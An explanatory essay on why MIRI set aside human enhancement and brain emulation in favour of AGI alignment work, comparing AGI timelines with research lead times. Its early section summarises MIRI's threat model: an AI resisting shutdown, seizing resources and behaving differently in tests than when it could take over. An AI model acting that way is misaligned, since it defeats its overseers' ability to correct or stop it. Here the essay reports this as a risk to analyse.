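# Why MIRI set aside human enhancement and brain emulation: AGI timelines against lead times

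## The human-first routes and the four tests they must pass

A human-first route is a plan in which enhanced or emulated humans exist before artificial general intelligence (AGI) and do the work of making AGI safe. AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expected AGI to arrive before anyone could make humans much smarter or copy them into software, so it gave these routes little weight. It is less clear whether timing was its only reason. One can also doubt that the techniques would work, that the resulting minds would still care about what humans care about, or that the research could go ahead without helping someone build AGI sooner.

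### MIRI and its case for alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that giving such a machine human values was a problem in its own right, and the institute turned to it. Researchers now call this problem alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI gave rise to the community blog LessWrong. Nate Soares, a former engineer at Google and Microsoft, was MIRI's executive director from 2015 to 2023 and then became its president, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He and Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

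In *The Problem*, MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, so AGI would quickly lead to artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. A system that can finish long, difficult projects must keep revising its plans until it gets the outcome, which MIRI regards as essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. Developers train a network until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing the goal in. In MIRI's view, this leaves the network with some unpredictable stand-in for the intended goal, much as natural selection for reproduction left humans with a taste for sweet and fatty food. Whatever that goal is, a system pursuing it would usually do better with nobody able to switch it off and with more resources, including the air, sunlight and matter humans depend on. Tests on weaker systems give little reassurance, because a system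 may behave quite differently when it has a real chance of taking over, and developers could not learn from a failure that killed them.

MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at upward of 90% if governments make no aggressive response in the near term. Other people who take the danger seriously give lower numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has at different times given 10% over twenty years and more than 50%. In an interview that IBTimes UK covered in October 2026 (*AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*), Soares put the probability of extinction within a decade above 50%. His figure is compatible with the 90% because it covers only a decade and allows for the possibility that governments act.

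### Better researchers instead of better AI

If alignment is too hard for the researchers alive today, one response is to produce better researchers before AGI exists. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't consider alignment unsolvable, but they say that people who believe they have solved it are very rarely right. Alchemists repeatedly fooled themselves into thinking they knew how to turn lead into gold, even though actually knowing ought to feel different from merely thinking one knows. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such errors and the scientist survives to learn from them, but with superintelligence the correction would come too late. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein, who reached general relativity from very little evidence by thinking hard.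 They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve what the best humans cannot would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They call humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest have the same basic motives as everyone else. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the same site, they add that smarter people who never solved alignment might still design better treaties and institutions, or speed up medicine and science enough to weaken the case for rushing towards superhuman AI.

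MIRI's term "pivotal act" belongs to a different kind of plan. It means an action that stops anyone from destroying the world with unaligned AGI, though MIRI's circle has also used it more loosely for any event that drastically improves the odds. In one common example, a tightly restricted AI scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed, giving each almost two centuries of thinking time per week. The copies are human, but the AI comes first, so its builders must already have aligned it well enough to trust it with the scanning. A human-first route doesn't need an aligned AI, but it must be completed before AGI arrives.

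### Three families of methods

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means creating software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, divides the job into scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a model, and running the model on sufficient hardware. Because a successful emulation would be software, its operators could copy it, speed it up, inspect its workings and try out changes.

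Genetic methods act before birth. In embryo selection for cognitive ability, parents who use in vitro fertilisation choose which embryo to implant using a polygenic score. The score predicts ability by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo or of the cells that form it.

The remaining family of methods works on living adults. Somatic editing changes genes in body cells, in this case brain cells. A brain-computer interface reads from or writes to the brain directly, and some proposals would use electrodes to link distant regions of one brain, or two people's brains. "Human intelligence augmentation" covers both the genetic and the adult methods. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) distinguishes emulation from all of these methods mainly because they start from a normal, working human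 brain and modify it, while emulation has to build one from nothing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who favours germline engineering, therefore considers emulation more difficult, speculative and risky.

### Timelines and lead time

A person's timelines are a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. People often summarize the distribution as a median or a range. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* gives a range for superintelligence rather than AGI. MIRI would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty.

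Lead time is the number of years from now until a route yields people or emulations able to do useful alignment research. It does not end on the day the technique first works. With germline methods, as Benson-Tilsen puts it, "the baby has to grow up", and a gifted eighteen-year-old still has to learn mathematics, computer science and whatever the field already knows. So the lead time $L$ has three parts:

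$$L = r + g + t$$

Here $r$ is the years of research before the technique is ready to use, $g$ the years of growing up, and $t$ the years of training. For an adult who receives a treatment, $g$ is zero and $t$ may be small. An emulation of a working researcher would need no time for either, so nearly all of its lead time is $r$.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a large number of the new researchers to need "years or decades" to do the work once they exist. With $w$ as those working years and $A$ as the years until AGI, the route is in time only if $A > L + w$. Since $A$ is uncertain, the useful quantity is the probability that this holds.

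An example with invented numbers shows how much time a childhood adds. If a germline technique needs 10 years of research, and the first children start useful work at 25 and take 10 years to solve the problem, the route takes 45 years. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives later than that should give the route at most a 20% chance of being in time. If a treatment for adults also needs 10 years of research, followed by 2 years of retraining and the same 10 years of work, that route takes 22 years. The 45-year estimate is also optimistic, because it counts from the first births and a research field needs many people.

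### The four tests

To be worth relying on, a human-first route must pass four tests. It must arrive before AGI. The gain in ability must be large enough to matter. The resulting minds must keep humane values, and the research must not hasten AGI.

A route can fail the arrival test, stated as the inequality above, in two ways. It may be too slow, in which case a later AGI date would let it pass, or it may never work. The physicist Richard Jones, for example, argues that emulating a brain would require simulating it at the level of molecules and that the project is infeasible. If he is right, emulation fails the test however late AGI arrives.

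No agreed figure exists for how large a gain would be enough. "One or two steps" beyond Einstein is too vague to serve as a measure. Benson-Tilsen gives a more exact target, which is many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. He puts the frequency of such people at about one in a trillion, so a world of eight billion would be unlikely to contain even one by chance. At six standard deviations, or one in a billion, it would contain about eight. He sets the target by guessing how hard unsolved philosophical problems are, so it is only a rough figure, but it is still useful for comparing methods. His optimistic ceiling for gene editing in adult brains is a gain of two or three standard deviations, which would leave an average person far below seven but might bring someone who started at four or five close to it or past it.

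Evolution gives another reason to doubt large gains. If it could have made some change to the brain and did not, the change probably did nothing for reproduction or harmed it, so easy improvements should be scarce. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law. There are exceptions, since a brain's higher energy use was a liability when food was short but hardly matters now. A LessWrong *FAQ* on weaker forms of amplification raises the more practical difficulty of finding good reason to believe that a method increases general intelligence at all. According to the *FAQ*, anyone who has such a reason can probably develop the method into a strong one.

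Yudkowsky and Soares are fairly relaxed about the values of modestly enhanced people, because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. Their conditions are that the people should be visibly altruistic at the start, the enhancement slow, and the institution around them well designed. They also accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry. Emulation is harder to defend on this point. Benson-Tilsen worries that the brain structures beneath the cortex, which have much to do with what a person values, vary more in physiology than the cortex and would take more scientific work to model. Engineers under pressure to get an emulation running might fill gaps in the model with whatever made the software perform, and end up with a capable mind whose values differed from the original person's.

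Brain research can hasten AGI by showing enough about how brains compute to let someone build AGI before any emulation works, a risk called neuromorphic spillover. Benson-Tilsen warns that even a partly successful emulation project could amount to a major AGI advance, and the resulting system would not have to fit inside a skull. Enhancement could also hasten AGI because some of the enhanced people might take jobs at AI companies. Benson-Tilsen's essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* covers ways human intelligence amplification (HIA) might raise the risk from AGI. Its companion, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, published under his username, tsvibt (2025), argues the opposite side, that cleverer humans would bring cures, cheap energy and general abundance without AGI, and so weaken the motive for building it. That may hold for people who want AGI for the sake of cures, but abundance would not obviously remove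 a company's motive to beat a rival.

### When a rejection rests on timelines

A person's rejection of a route rests on timelines if changing the AGI date alone would reverse it. This reversal check holds fixed everything else the person believes about the route, including its lead time.

Suppose a funder turns down a germline editing programme. She accepts that it would produce brilliant, decent adults in 35 years and that AI developers would learn nothing from it, but she expects AGI in 12 years. She would fund the programme if she were convinced that AGI was 80 years away, so her rejection passes the check for being based on timelines.

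Another funder might turn down a brain-scanning project with the same 35-year lead time. He too expects AGI in 12 years, but he refuses because he thinks the early results would teach AI developers how the cortex learns. His rejection fails the check because he would still refuse if he were convinced that AGI was 80 years away. He might even refuse more firmly, since the project could then deprive the world of decades of safety instead of a few years.

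In practice, objections often don't separate the tests cleanly. A critic who thinks a route is both too late and too dangerous may mention only the lateness because it is quicker to say. His objection then seems to depend on dates, though he would still reject the route if the dates changed. Conversely, an objection that a method yields too little may depend partly on the date. Benson-Tilsen ties the size of gain he wants to the time available, which he takes to be some decades. With two centuries, less gifted researchers might be enough.

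The check therefore depends on what someone would have concluded if they had assumed a different date, which people seldom write down. Yudkowsky and Soares have done so in places, but MIRI published little about these routes between 2020 and 2022, so any answer for those years is partly inference.

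## MIRI's case that AGI would come first

### The order of technologies

Yudkowsky (2008) gave an early statement of MIRI's reasoning in his chapter on AI for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his August 2006 draft, Yudkowsky (2006) recalled weighing human enhancement against AI at the start of his career and choosing AI, mainly because he did not expect any technique for taking people beyond the human range to arrive in time to affect the development of self-improving AI. He wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised to be wrong, and that he might switch jobs if a technique turned out to be easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

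He expected biological enhancement to be slow for several reasons. The brain did not evolve to be easy to modify, so engineers would spend a long time working around its design. Regulators might refuse to approve experiments on people. Even geniuses take years to learn their field, and the faster an enhanced person has to learn it, the harder the enhancement becomes.

He based his argument about whole brain emulation on the order in which technologies arrive, without naming any date. Suppose someone wants to upload a person neuron by neuron and then make the resulting mind steadily smarter. The software must reproduce every quirk of biology that affects thinking, so it needs far more computing power than the brain. Scanning in that much detail would most probably require molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds with individual molecules. The same technology could probably produce a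 desktop computer more powerful than all living human brains together. For some years before the first upload, researchers would also have extremely detailed pictures of neural circuits at work and would be trying hard to understand them. To make the upload smarter, they would have to know how the brain's high-level functions contribute to intelligence.

Anyone who had all of this would have much more computing power than an AI requires, and probably better cognitive science too. Yudkowsky therefore found it implausible that uploading and upgrading would come before somebody had built an AI. He compared the project to scaling up a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which he thought would be harder than building the aeroplane.

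If Yudkowsky was right, a late AGI date does not by itself help uploading. The inequality $A > L + w$ treats the years until AGI ($A$) and the lead time ($L$) as separate quantities, but in his view much of the knowledge that shortens one also shortens the other. If AGI is late because nobody understands how intelligence works, upgraded uploads will be late for the same reason. They could come first if something, such as a law against building AGI, held back AI but not brain research.

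The argument is weaker against the more modest plan of copying a brain without upgrading it. Yudkowsky said he had deliberately chosen an extreme case to attack, and some of his steps apply only to upgrading. A project that copied a talented researcher and ran the copies at high speed would not need to know how the brain's high-level functions work. AI developers would still have the big computers, but they would also have to work out what to program. In a footnote, Yudkowsky also allowed that electron microscopy or optical sectioning might be able to scan a whole brain. In that case, nanotechnology and the enormous computers it would bring need not come first.

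Some of Yudkowsky's other doubts were unrelated to timing. A method that raised an average person's IQ to 140 would not improve on the world's best minds, and he thought it might be better to find an extremely smart living person to work on the problem. A method that went well past the human range would risk the person's sanity, since even a change in neurotransmitter balance can trigger schizophrenia. A brilliant but malicious augmented human might also build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky held these views with limited confidence and said he did not strongly believe that AI was the easier or safer route.

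He also doubted that anyone could shift the date of AGI by much. A small group can speed up a good technology alone, but in his classification, slowing a dangerous one takes most of the world, and halting it tends to take everyone's cooperation, which he considered impossible to get. He therefore advised people who wanted enhanced humans to arrive first to work hard on speeding up enhancement. He would not stop work on AI safety in the hope that they succeeded, because waiting could be fatal if AI came first. In a later interview, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he spoke of an "unknown deadline" and said that no law could delay AI for very long, though MIRI has since come to support such a delay.

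Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before Soares, and Anna Salamon had a different reason for concentrating on machines. Their chapter, published in 2012, was about the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as intelligent machines build better ones. In the *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, they argued that digital intelligence had a significant probability of appearing within a century, barring a global catastrophe. They set aside the enhancement of biological humans because digital minds have advantages, such as being easy to copy, that make an explosion likely. This explains why digital minds would matter more, but does not show that they would come sooner. It also does not count against whole brain emulation, because emulations are just as easy to copy.

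### The 2017 plan

In April 2017, MIRI reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that its researchers, on average, gave moderately more probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They had no consensus on timelines, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have developed AGI by 2035.

Several developments had changed MIRI's view. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which would probably attract more talent. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI research group had all made AGI their stated goal, and such groups were showing clearer signs of profitability. Within a few months, Go programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo had also gone from losing to the weakest professional players to dominating the best, using contemporary techniques and a great deal of computing power. MIRI concluded that AI might reach human ability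 in other areas with fewer conceptual breakthroughs than MIRI had thought.

Because its timelines had shortened, MIRI gave more weight to research that could produce results before AGI arrived, and to scenarios in which AGI resembled the machine-learning systems of the day. It also kept its new exploratory research private, partly to avoid helping anyone build AGI sooner, which would leave less time for alignment. A preference for early results counts against any slow project, although MIRI did not explicitly apply it to human enhancement.

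The fullest account of MIRI's strategy in this period is in its fundraiser of December 2017. MIRI (2017) started from the outcome it wanted, asked what the likeliest way of getting there was, and repeated the question until it reached something that people could do immediately. The chain has eight steps:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about, with regard for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that nobody could yet say much with confidence about what that future looks like. Anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
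2. To avoid rushing, humanity needs a stable period in which to gain the necessary knowledge and abilities. Decision-makers might develop better judgment and reasoning during this time, and researchers might solve the full alignment problem for autonomous AGI.
3. Before a stable period can begin, someone has to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under that pressure to turn out very badly.
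4. Ending the acute risk period takes some powerful technology, and MIRI saw a number of plausible candidates.
5. The likeliest way to get such a technology soon enough is to have AGI systems develop it. They would work on a fairly small set of concrete tasks in science and engineering.
6. This requires a "minimal aligned AGI", which is an aligned AGI with only the capabilities it needs for those tasks. MIRI expected alignment to be very hard already and thought that every extra capability would make it harder.
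7. The project that builds this system needs a large enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety. It also needs tight security, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good. Its developers must understand the system well enough to account for what each part of its thinking is doing.
8. Leading researchers therefore have to steer towards designs that are comparatively easy to understand and align. MIRI did not expect most other designs to be alignable afterwards without delays of several years.

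MIRI directed its own research at the last of these steps. It did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions in the seventh.

MIRI granted that several technologies might end the acute risk period, but it expected AGI to come "before any other (meta)technology" that could do so. That premise excludes the other routes, including human enhancement and brain emulation. The prefix "meta" presumably covers technologies used mainly to produce other technologies. Enhanced researchers and emulations fit that description well, since people would want them for what they could invent. But MIRI named neither, so it is an inference that it had them in mind.

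MIRI's premise is that AGI would arrive before the alternatives, not that the alternatives would be dangerous or would not work. The main reason Yudkowsky gave in 2006 was similar in this respect. MIRI offered little support for the premise in the fundraiser. It referred readers to its April update and to Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, and admitted that it had not yet written up much of its strategic thinking in detail.

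Eight months earlier, MIRI had thought it fairly likely that nobody would have AGI by 2035. That estimate is compatible with the premise that AGI would come first, because AGI could arrive in 2050 and still precede everything else. The premise therefore depends as much on slow estimates for the alternatives as on fast ones for AGI. MIRI published no lead times for enhancement or emulation in either document.

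The plan also reverses the order of a human-first route. It leaves better human judgment and a full solution to alignment to the stable period, after a limited AGI has made the world safe. This makes the job easier for today's researchers, who would only have to align a system that performs a narrow set of tasks. But they would still have to succeed with an AGI themselves, which the human-first route was supposed to leave to enhanced researchers.

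### Likeliest route and neglected routes

MIRI called its chain the "mainline" success scenario. It added in a footnote that other paths to good outcomes were less probable, but still probable enough that the global community should allocate marginal resources to them. MIRI did not list these paths, and the wording does not exclude human enhancement or emulation. The footnote does show that MIRI was ranking the options and thought that lower-ranked ones could still deserve resources.

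MIRI expected to spend about $2.8 million in 2018, mostly on expanding its research staff, and it did not know of a better place for additional donations. If its funding grew tenfold and it could not hire any faster, it would probably start new initiatives that approached AI risk from other angles. With its existing budget, it would have to leave work on the less likely paths to others.

MIRI's method of ranking has a consequence that is easy to miss. It asked how a good outcome would most likely have come about, supposing that one did come about. The answer depends on which technology arrives first and also on how often each order of arrival ends well. Let $p$ be the probability that AGI comes first, $a$ the chance of a good outcome if it does, and $b$ the chance of a good outcome if enhanced or emulated humans come first. If those are the only two possibilities, the share of good outcomes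 that come from the human-first route is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 95% chance of coming first and a 5% chance of going well if it does, and that a human-first world has a 50% chance of going well. Then 34% of the good outcomes come from the human-first route, and AGI-first remains the main route. If the chance that AGI goes well drops from 5% to 1%, the human-first share rises to 72%, even though the chance that AGI comes first is still 95%.

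Someone who becomes more pessimistic about alignment can therefore move human enhancement to the top of the list without changing any estimated dates. MIRI became more pessimistic about alignment over the next three years.

### The deadline, 2020 to 2022

In 2017 MIRI began private research to find new foundations for building AI that people could understand and align more easily than systems trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard method of machine learning, which makes many small adjustments to a network to reduce its errors. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI (2020), published a year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had executed it badly, the subject was too difficult,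 or the underlying theory was wrong.

Part of the reason was that Soares felt they were moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment looked. He described the whole field as "working under a deadline", though he did not say when the deadline was. He therefore thought a group making slow progress would do better to give up and start something with a real chance of putting the first AGI systems on alignable foundations.

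MIRI listed three possible next plans and noted that it could combine them. It might house a range of research approaches aimed at a new path to alignment. It might explore for a while and then commit to one entirely new approach, if it found one with a real chance of ensuring good outcomes from AGI. Or it might pursue ideas from the 2017 research in another form. None of these is a human-first route, since all three assume that somebody will build AGI and that MIRI's job is to work out how to make it safe.

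The list was only a sample, so it is weak evidence about anything missing from it. Still, a plan to breed or build cleverer researchers would have suited MIRI's stated difficulty rather well, since its leaders had lost confidence in their own programme and remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives others had proposed. The deadline may explain why the list omits such a plan, because an organisation that abandons a three-year-old programme for being too slow is unlikely to start one that must wait for children to grow up. MIRI did not make this argument itself, and the argument would not apply in the same way to treatments for adults.

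In a 2021 response to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Soares put the probability of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. An extract from the response opens the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an edited transcript of a chat with mostly anonymous participants in September of that year. Soares thought the remaining gap between AI and AGI was plausibly smaller than the gap AI had crossed since 1970. He wrote that fifteen years earlier, people had pointed to image recognition, Go and programming assistance as things AI could not do, and nearly all of those barriers had since fallen. The remaining barriers were mostly hard to name. He argued that experts can point to specific technical hurdles when a technology is very far away, and that AI had left that stage a few years before.

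He also expected forecasts based on computing power to be too conservative. He saw no need to assume that human-level intelligence takes as much computation as a human brain performs, and he thought new insights might play a large part over fifty years.

Soares knew of no project that seemed to be on the brink of AGI, but he would not have been very shocked to learn of one. He thought the news might not come for ten or twenty years, or it might come in two, and if it came in two, he would have no right to complain that there should have been a warning first. He gave these figures to illustrate his uncertainty and attached no probabilities to them.

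Yudkowsky was even less willing to give numbers. In his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he criticised attempts to date AGI by comparing computers with brains, including an influential estimate by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought naming particular years was harmful, but acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median estimate for AGI "well before 2050".

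MIRI set aside human enhancement because it thought AGI might come at almost any time and would probably arrive before the alternatives, not because it was certain AGI would come within a few years. None of the statements above is a confident forecast of AGI within a decade. In April 2017 MIRI gave substantial probability to a world without AGI eighteen years later. Soares's 85% covers 49 years, and a median "well before 2050" could fall in the 2030s or early 2040s. MIRI's view was still a good reason to avoid a plan that works only if AGI is late, though in 2017 MIRI thought less likely paths deserved some attention.

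### What Yudkowsky recommended in 2021

In the September 2021 chat, a participant asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign researchers if he could. His first thought was that he didn't know. He considered the situation incredibly grim and saw no way out through hard work alone. His best suggestion was to prepare for a miracle, by which he meant some fact about the world that contradicted his model in a helpful way.

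He thought the main difficulty was technical. Once one group had AGI, he expected others to have it between three months and two years later, and eventually one of them would run it carelessly and kill everyone. The leading group would therefore have to use its own AGI to stop the others, and aligning a system powerful enough to do that would take longer than the time it had. Coordination among a handful of companies or governments would not be enough.

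This adds a second time limit to the one set by the arrival of AGI. Alignment researchers might still use the interval between the first AGI and the last, because they would finally have a real system to study. A human-first route would gain almost nothing from it. Two years is too short to raise a child, and it would help with an adult treatment or an emulation only if that were already nearly ready.

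Yudkowsky's practical proposals in reply were about AI research. He wanted to work on unpublished machine-learning projects with people he could trust, and he had a few ideas to test if someone made that possible. He also wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep discoveries secret without losing pay or promotion. He saw the time remaining before AGI as a common resource that researchers used up whenever they published results to gain status. Such secrecy would raise $A$ a little and so also help a human-first route, but Yudkowsky wanted the extra time for aligning AI.

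None of these replies assesses uploading or enhancement as a plan. A participant mentioned human genetic modification as an example of research that public hostility had slowed. Yudkowsky answered that the public's reaction had ruled out the good uses along with the bad and had driven the science into other countries. He was talking about how fear spreads and gave no opinion on whether genetically modified people could help with alignment.

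That same month he argued that ending the danger required an AGI. If people could do it without one, he reasoned, they could do it right away, and as far as he could tell no such act existed. His argument covers only what people can do now. An advocate of enhancement would say that the whole point of producing much smarter people was that they might later manage it without an AGI.

At least two things could explain why MIRI did not discuss these routes. It may still have believed, as in 2017, that AGI would come before any of them, and seen no need to repeat it. Or it may have thought them worth pursuing but left them to other people, which would be consistent with the 2017 footnote. Neither explanation requires MIRI to have decided that enhancement was dangerous or impossible. The first seems more likely, since Soares wrote so much about deadlines and Yudkowsky was so grim about the time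 available, but nobody at MIRI confirmed it in these documents.

### Yudkowsky's list of 2023

In a mid-2023 reply, Yudkowsky named human intelligence augmentation as the best agenda for a new organisation. He ruled out genetically modified (GM) children for lack of time, writing "No time for GM kids to grow up". He still included uploading, linking people's brains together, and genetic changes that would take effect in adults.

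He excluded the children because of $g$, the lead-time formula's term for the years of growing up, which is zero for every route he kept. His objection passes the reversal check as far as it goes, since someone who thinks there is no time for children to grow up might welcome them if there were more time. It also suggests he thought AGI would probably arrive before the early 2040s, when the first children to benefit would have reached adulthood even if the technique had been ready that year. This is a stronger claim about dates than anything he or Soares published in 2021, but it is inferred from half a sentence in a short reply.

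Dropping $g$ doesn't make the remaining routes fast either. The research needed for an emulation could easily take longer than the roughly eighteen years the children would have needed. Yudkowsky gave no lead times for the routes he kept. He may have listed uploading but not genetically modified children because he thought only uploading had even a small chance of arriving in time.

Uploading is the surprising entry, because Yudkowsky had argued in 2006 that anyone able to upload and upgrade a human would already be able to build an AI. He may have changed his mind, but he need not have, because the question in 2023 was which agenda would be best for a new organisation. The best agenda is the one where extra effort does the most good, and it can be a long shot if everything else looks worse. By 2021 Yudkowsky saw no obvious way to win with AI alignment, and the calculation with invented numbers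 shows how such pessimism can raise the rank of a route that is still likely to be late. On this reading, MIRI's view of which technology would come first stayed the same, but it lost most of its hope for alignment.

Yudkowsky may instead have been assuming a delay in AGI. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in 2025, reads him as recommending intelligence augmentation on the assumption that the world has "unstably delayed" AGI for a while. That may be accurate for Yudkowsky's later statements, but it fits the 2023 reply less well. A delay of a few decades would give the children time to grow up, so any delay he had in mind then must have been short.

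In that reply, he did not rule out any of the routes as infeasible. By 2025 he and Soares were saying openly that human enhancement seemed possible. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they reached this view after speaking with a number of biotechnology researchers.

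## The case for pursuing enhancement despite short timelines

In 2023, Yudkowsky ruled out genetically modified children because they would not have time to grow up before AGI arrived. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates germline engineering, thinks the arrival date of AGI is too uncertain to justify abandoning a slow approach.

Benson-Tilsen joined MIRI in June 2017, according to Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, two months after MIRI reported that its timelines had shortened. Mother Jones (2026) describes him as a former MIRI researcher. An extract from its article in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* adds that after seven years he concluded he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and that he doubts anyone is. If he spent all seven years at MIRI, he left in about 2024, but the count may include work elsewhere. On the funding site Manifund, he describes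 himself as "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement".

### The argument

Benson-Tilsen set out an early version in July 2023, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, and a fuller one in 2026. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody has good grounds for being more than about 80% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years.
2. A good deal of probability therefore belongs on later dates.
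3. If AGI comes later, having enhanced people some years sooner could prevent a catastrophe.
4. Funders and researchers who expect AGI soon will, between them, neglect the later dates, even if each of them reasons well.

By AGI he means a machine that can think originally and improve itself, and that could probably take over the world soon after someone built it. His dates may be later than other people's partly because this is a higher bar than matching humans across most cognitive work.

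In 2023 he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% chance of arriving in roughly the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. He warned that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would require, except that nobody seemed to have it yet. The argument does not require dates this late, since someone who is 80% confident of AGI within 15 years still leaves a 20% chance that it takes longer.

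The third premise follows from the inequality $A > L + w$, in which taking a year off the lead time $L$ has the same effect as adding a year to $A$, the time until AGI. Benson-Tilsen similarly wrote in 2023 that if alignment is too hard for today's researchers but not for enhanced ones, producing enhanced humans a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. However, a shorter lead time changes the outcome only if AGI arrives within the period gained. For example, extra funding might let enhanced people finish their work in year 40 instead of year 50. If AGI arrives before year 40, they are still too late, and if it arrives after year 50, they would have been in time without the funding.

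### Do today's methods already contain what AGI needs?

The first premise is the most contested. Benson-Tilsen defended it in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with fellow alignment researcher Abram Demski. He understood Demski to put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 60%.

Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that computers do not contain by default. Evolution found them through a very long and varied search, and he sees no strong evidence that AI researchers have found all or most of them. He concludes that, without such evidence, people know little about when AGI will arrive and should spread their probability over many decades.

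The obvious counter-evidence is what AI systems can already do, most of which Benson-Tilsen attributes to their training data. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, learn from huge quantities of human writing, so they can pick up skills that people already worked out. In 2026 he described this as copying crystallized intelligence, meaning accumulated knowledge and skill, without much of the fluid intelligence that people used to produce it. He also pointed out that models need far more examples than humans to learn the same thing.

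When a person talks fluently about an abstract branch of mathematics, a listener can safely assume that the person would recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar setting. Benson-Tilsen thinks this assumption fails for language models, which makes their performance weaker evidence of general intelligence. People surprised by what the models could do were right to conclude that the models were more general than they had expected. He thinks they should also have concluded that the tasks needed less general intelligence than they had thought, and that many of them did not.

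He doubts that models could learn the missing ability from text, because people write down so little of how they think. Mathematicians, for example, publish proofs but leave out nearly all the false starts and half-formed ideas that came before. He also doesn't expect AI assistance to more than about double the speed of the research that matters, because most scientists never have the kind of idea this research needs, and saving them some programming time would not give them one.

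Demski agreed with several of these criticisms. In mid-2025 he found that models explained textbook mathematics well but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a new way. He thought developers could overcome such weaknesses because they had already changed their training methods twice. The early models imitated text, which limited them to roughly what people could write. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI added training on human ratings, and the limit became what people could recognise as a good answer. Developers also trained the reasoning models of 2024 on problems that a computer could mark, so the models could discover methods that no person had shown them. Demski expected more such changes. He added that developers can keep trying after a failure, whereas a failure to align a superintelligence might be final. AI could also speed up research without being creative, by taking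 over routine work and leaving human researchers more time for new ideas.

Later progress has favoured Demski. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's 2026 argument pointed to models such as Claude Mythos and Astra, which had found new theorems and ways to break into software, and said that the case against AI reasoning had weakened. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had never expressed much scepticism about AI proving theorems or hacking computers, which is consistent with his earlier statements. When a reader of his 2023 essay asked what AI would not do soon, he named inventing mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, doing insightful science unaided, and matching existing language models with 300 times less training data. A new theorem about existing concepts meets none of these conditions. But he also said that a system might meet the last one through a shortcut he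 would dismiss as irrelevant. He is entitled to rely on judgments he can't fully specify, as everyone does, but this leaves his critics with few ways to prove him wrong.

Another commenter gave a better reply, disputing the claim that models mostly copy. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers can acquire skills that even the people who set the problems lack. The commenter argued that the remaining step is for AI to identify gaps in its own abilities and write new exercises to fill them, and thought the models of 2031 could probably do this. Benson-Tilsen found this fairly plausible, though he expected progress to stall at many points. If the commenter is right, the training data explain much less than Benson-Tilsen supposes. But the commenter also expected this kind of self-improvement to be slow at first, and thought it might take many years to lead to the fast kind.

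Demski's forecast was also less settled than a figure of 60% makes it look. He admitted that his median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to some colleagues and only years away after he talked to others. He also expected the yearly chance of superintelligence to fall steeply after 2030, because spending on computing could not keep growing as fast. Someone with that view can have a median before 2030 and still assign a lot of probability to dates decades later.

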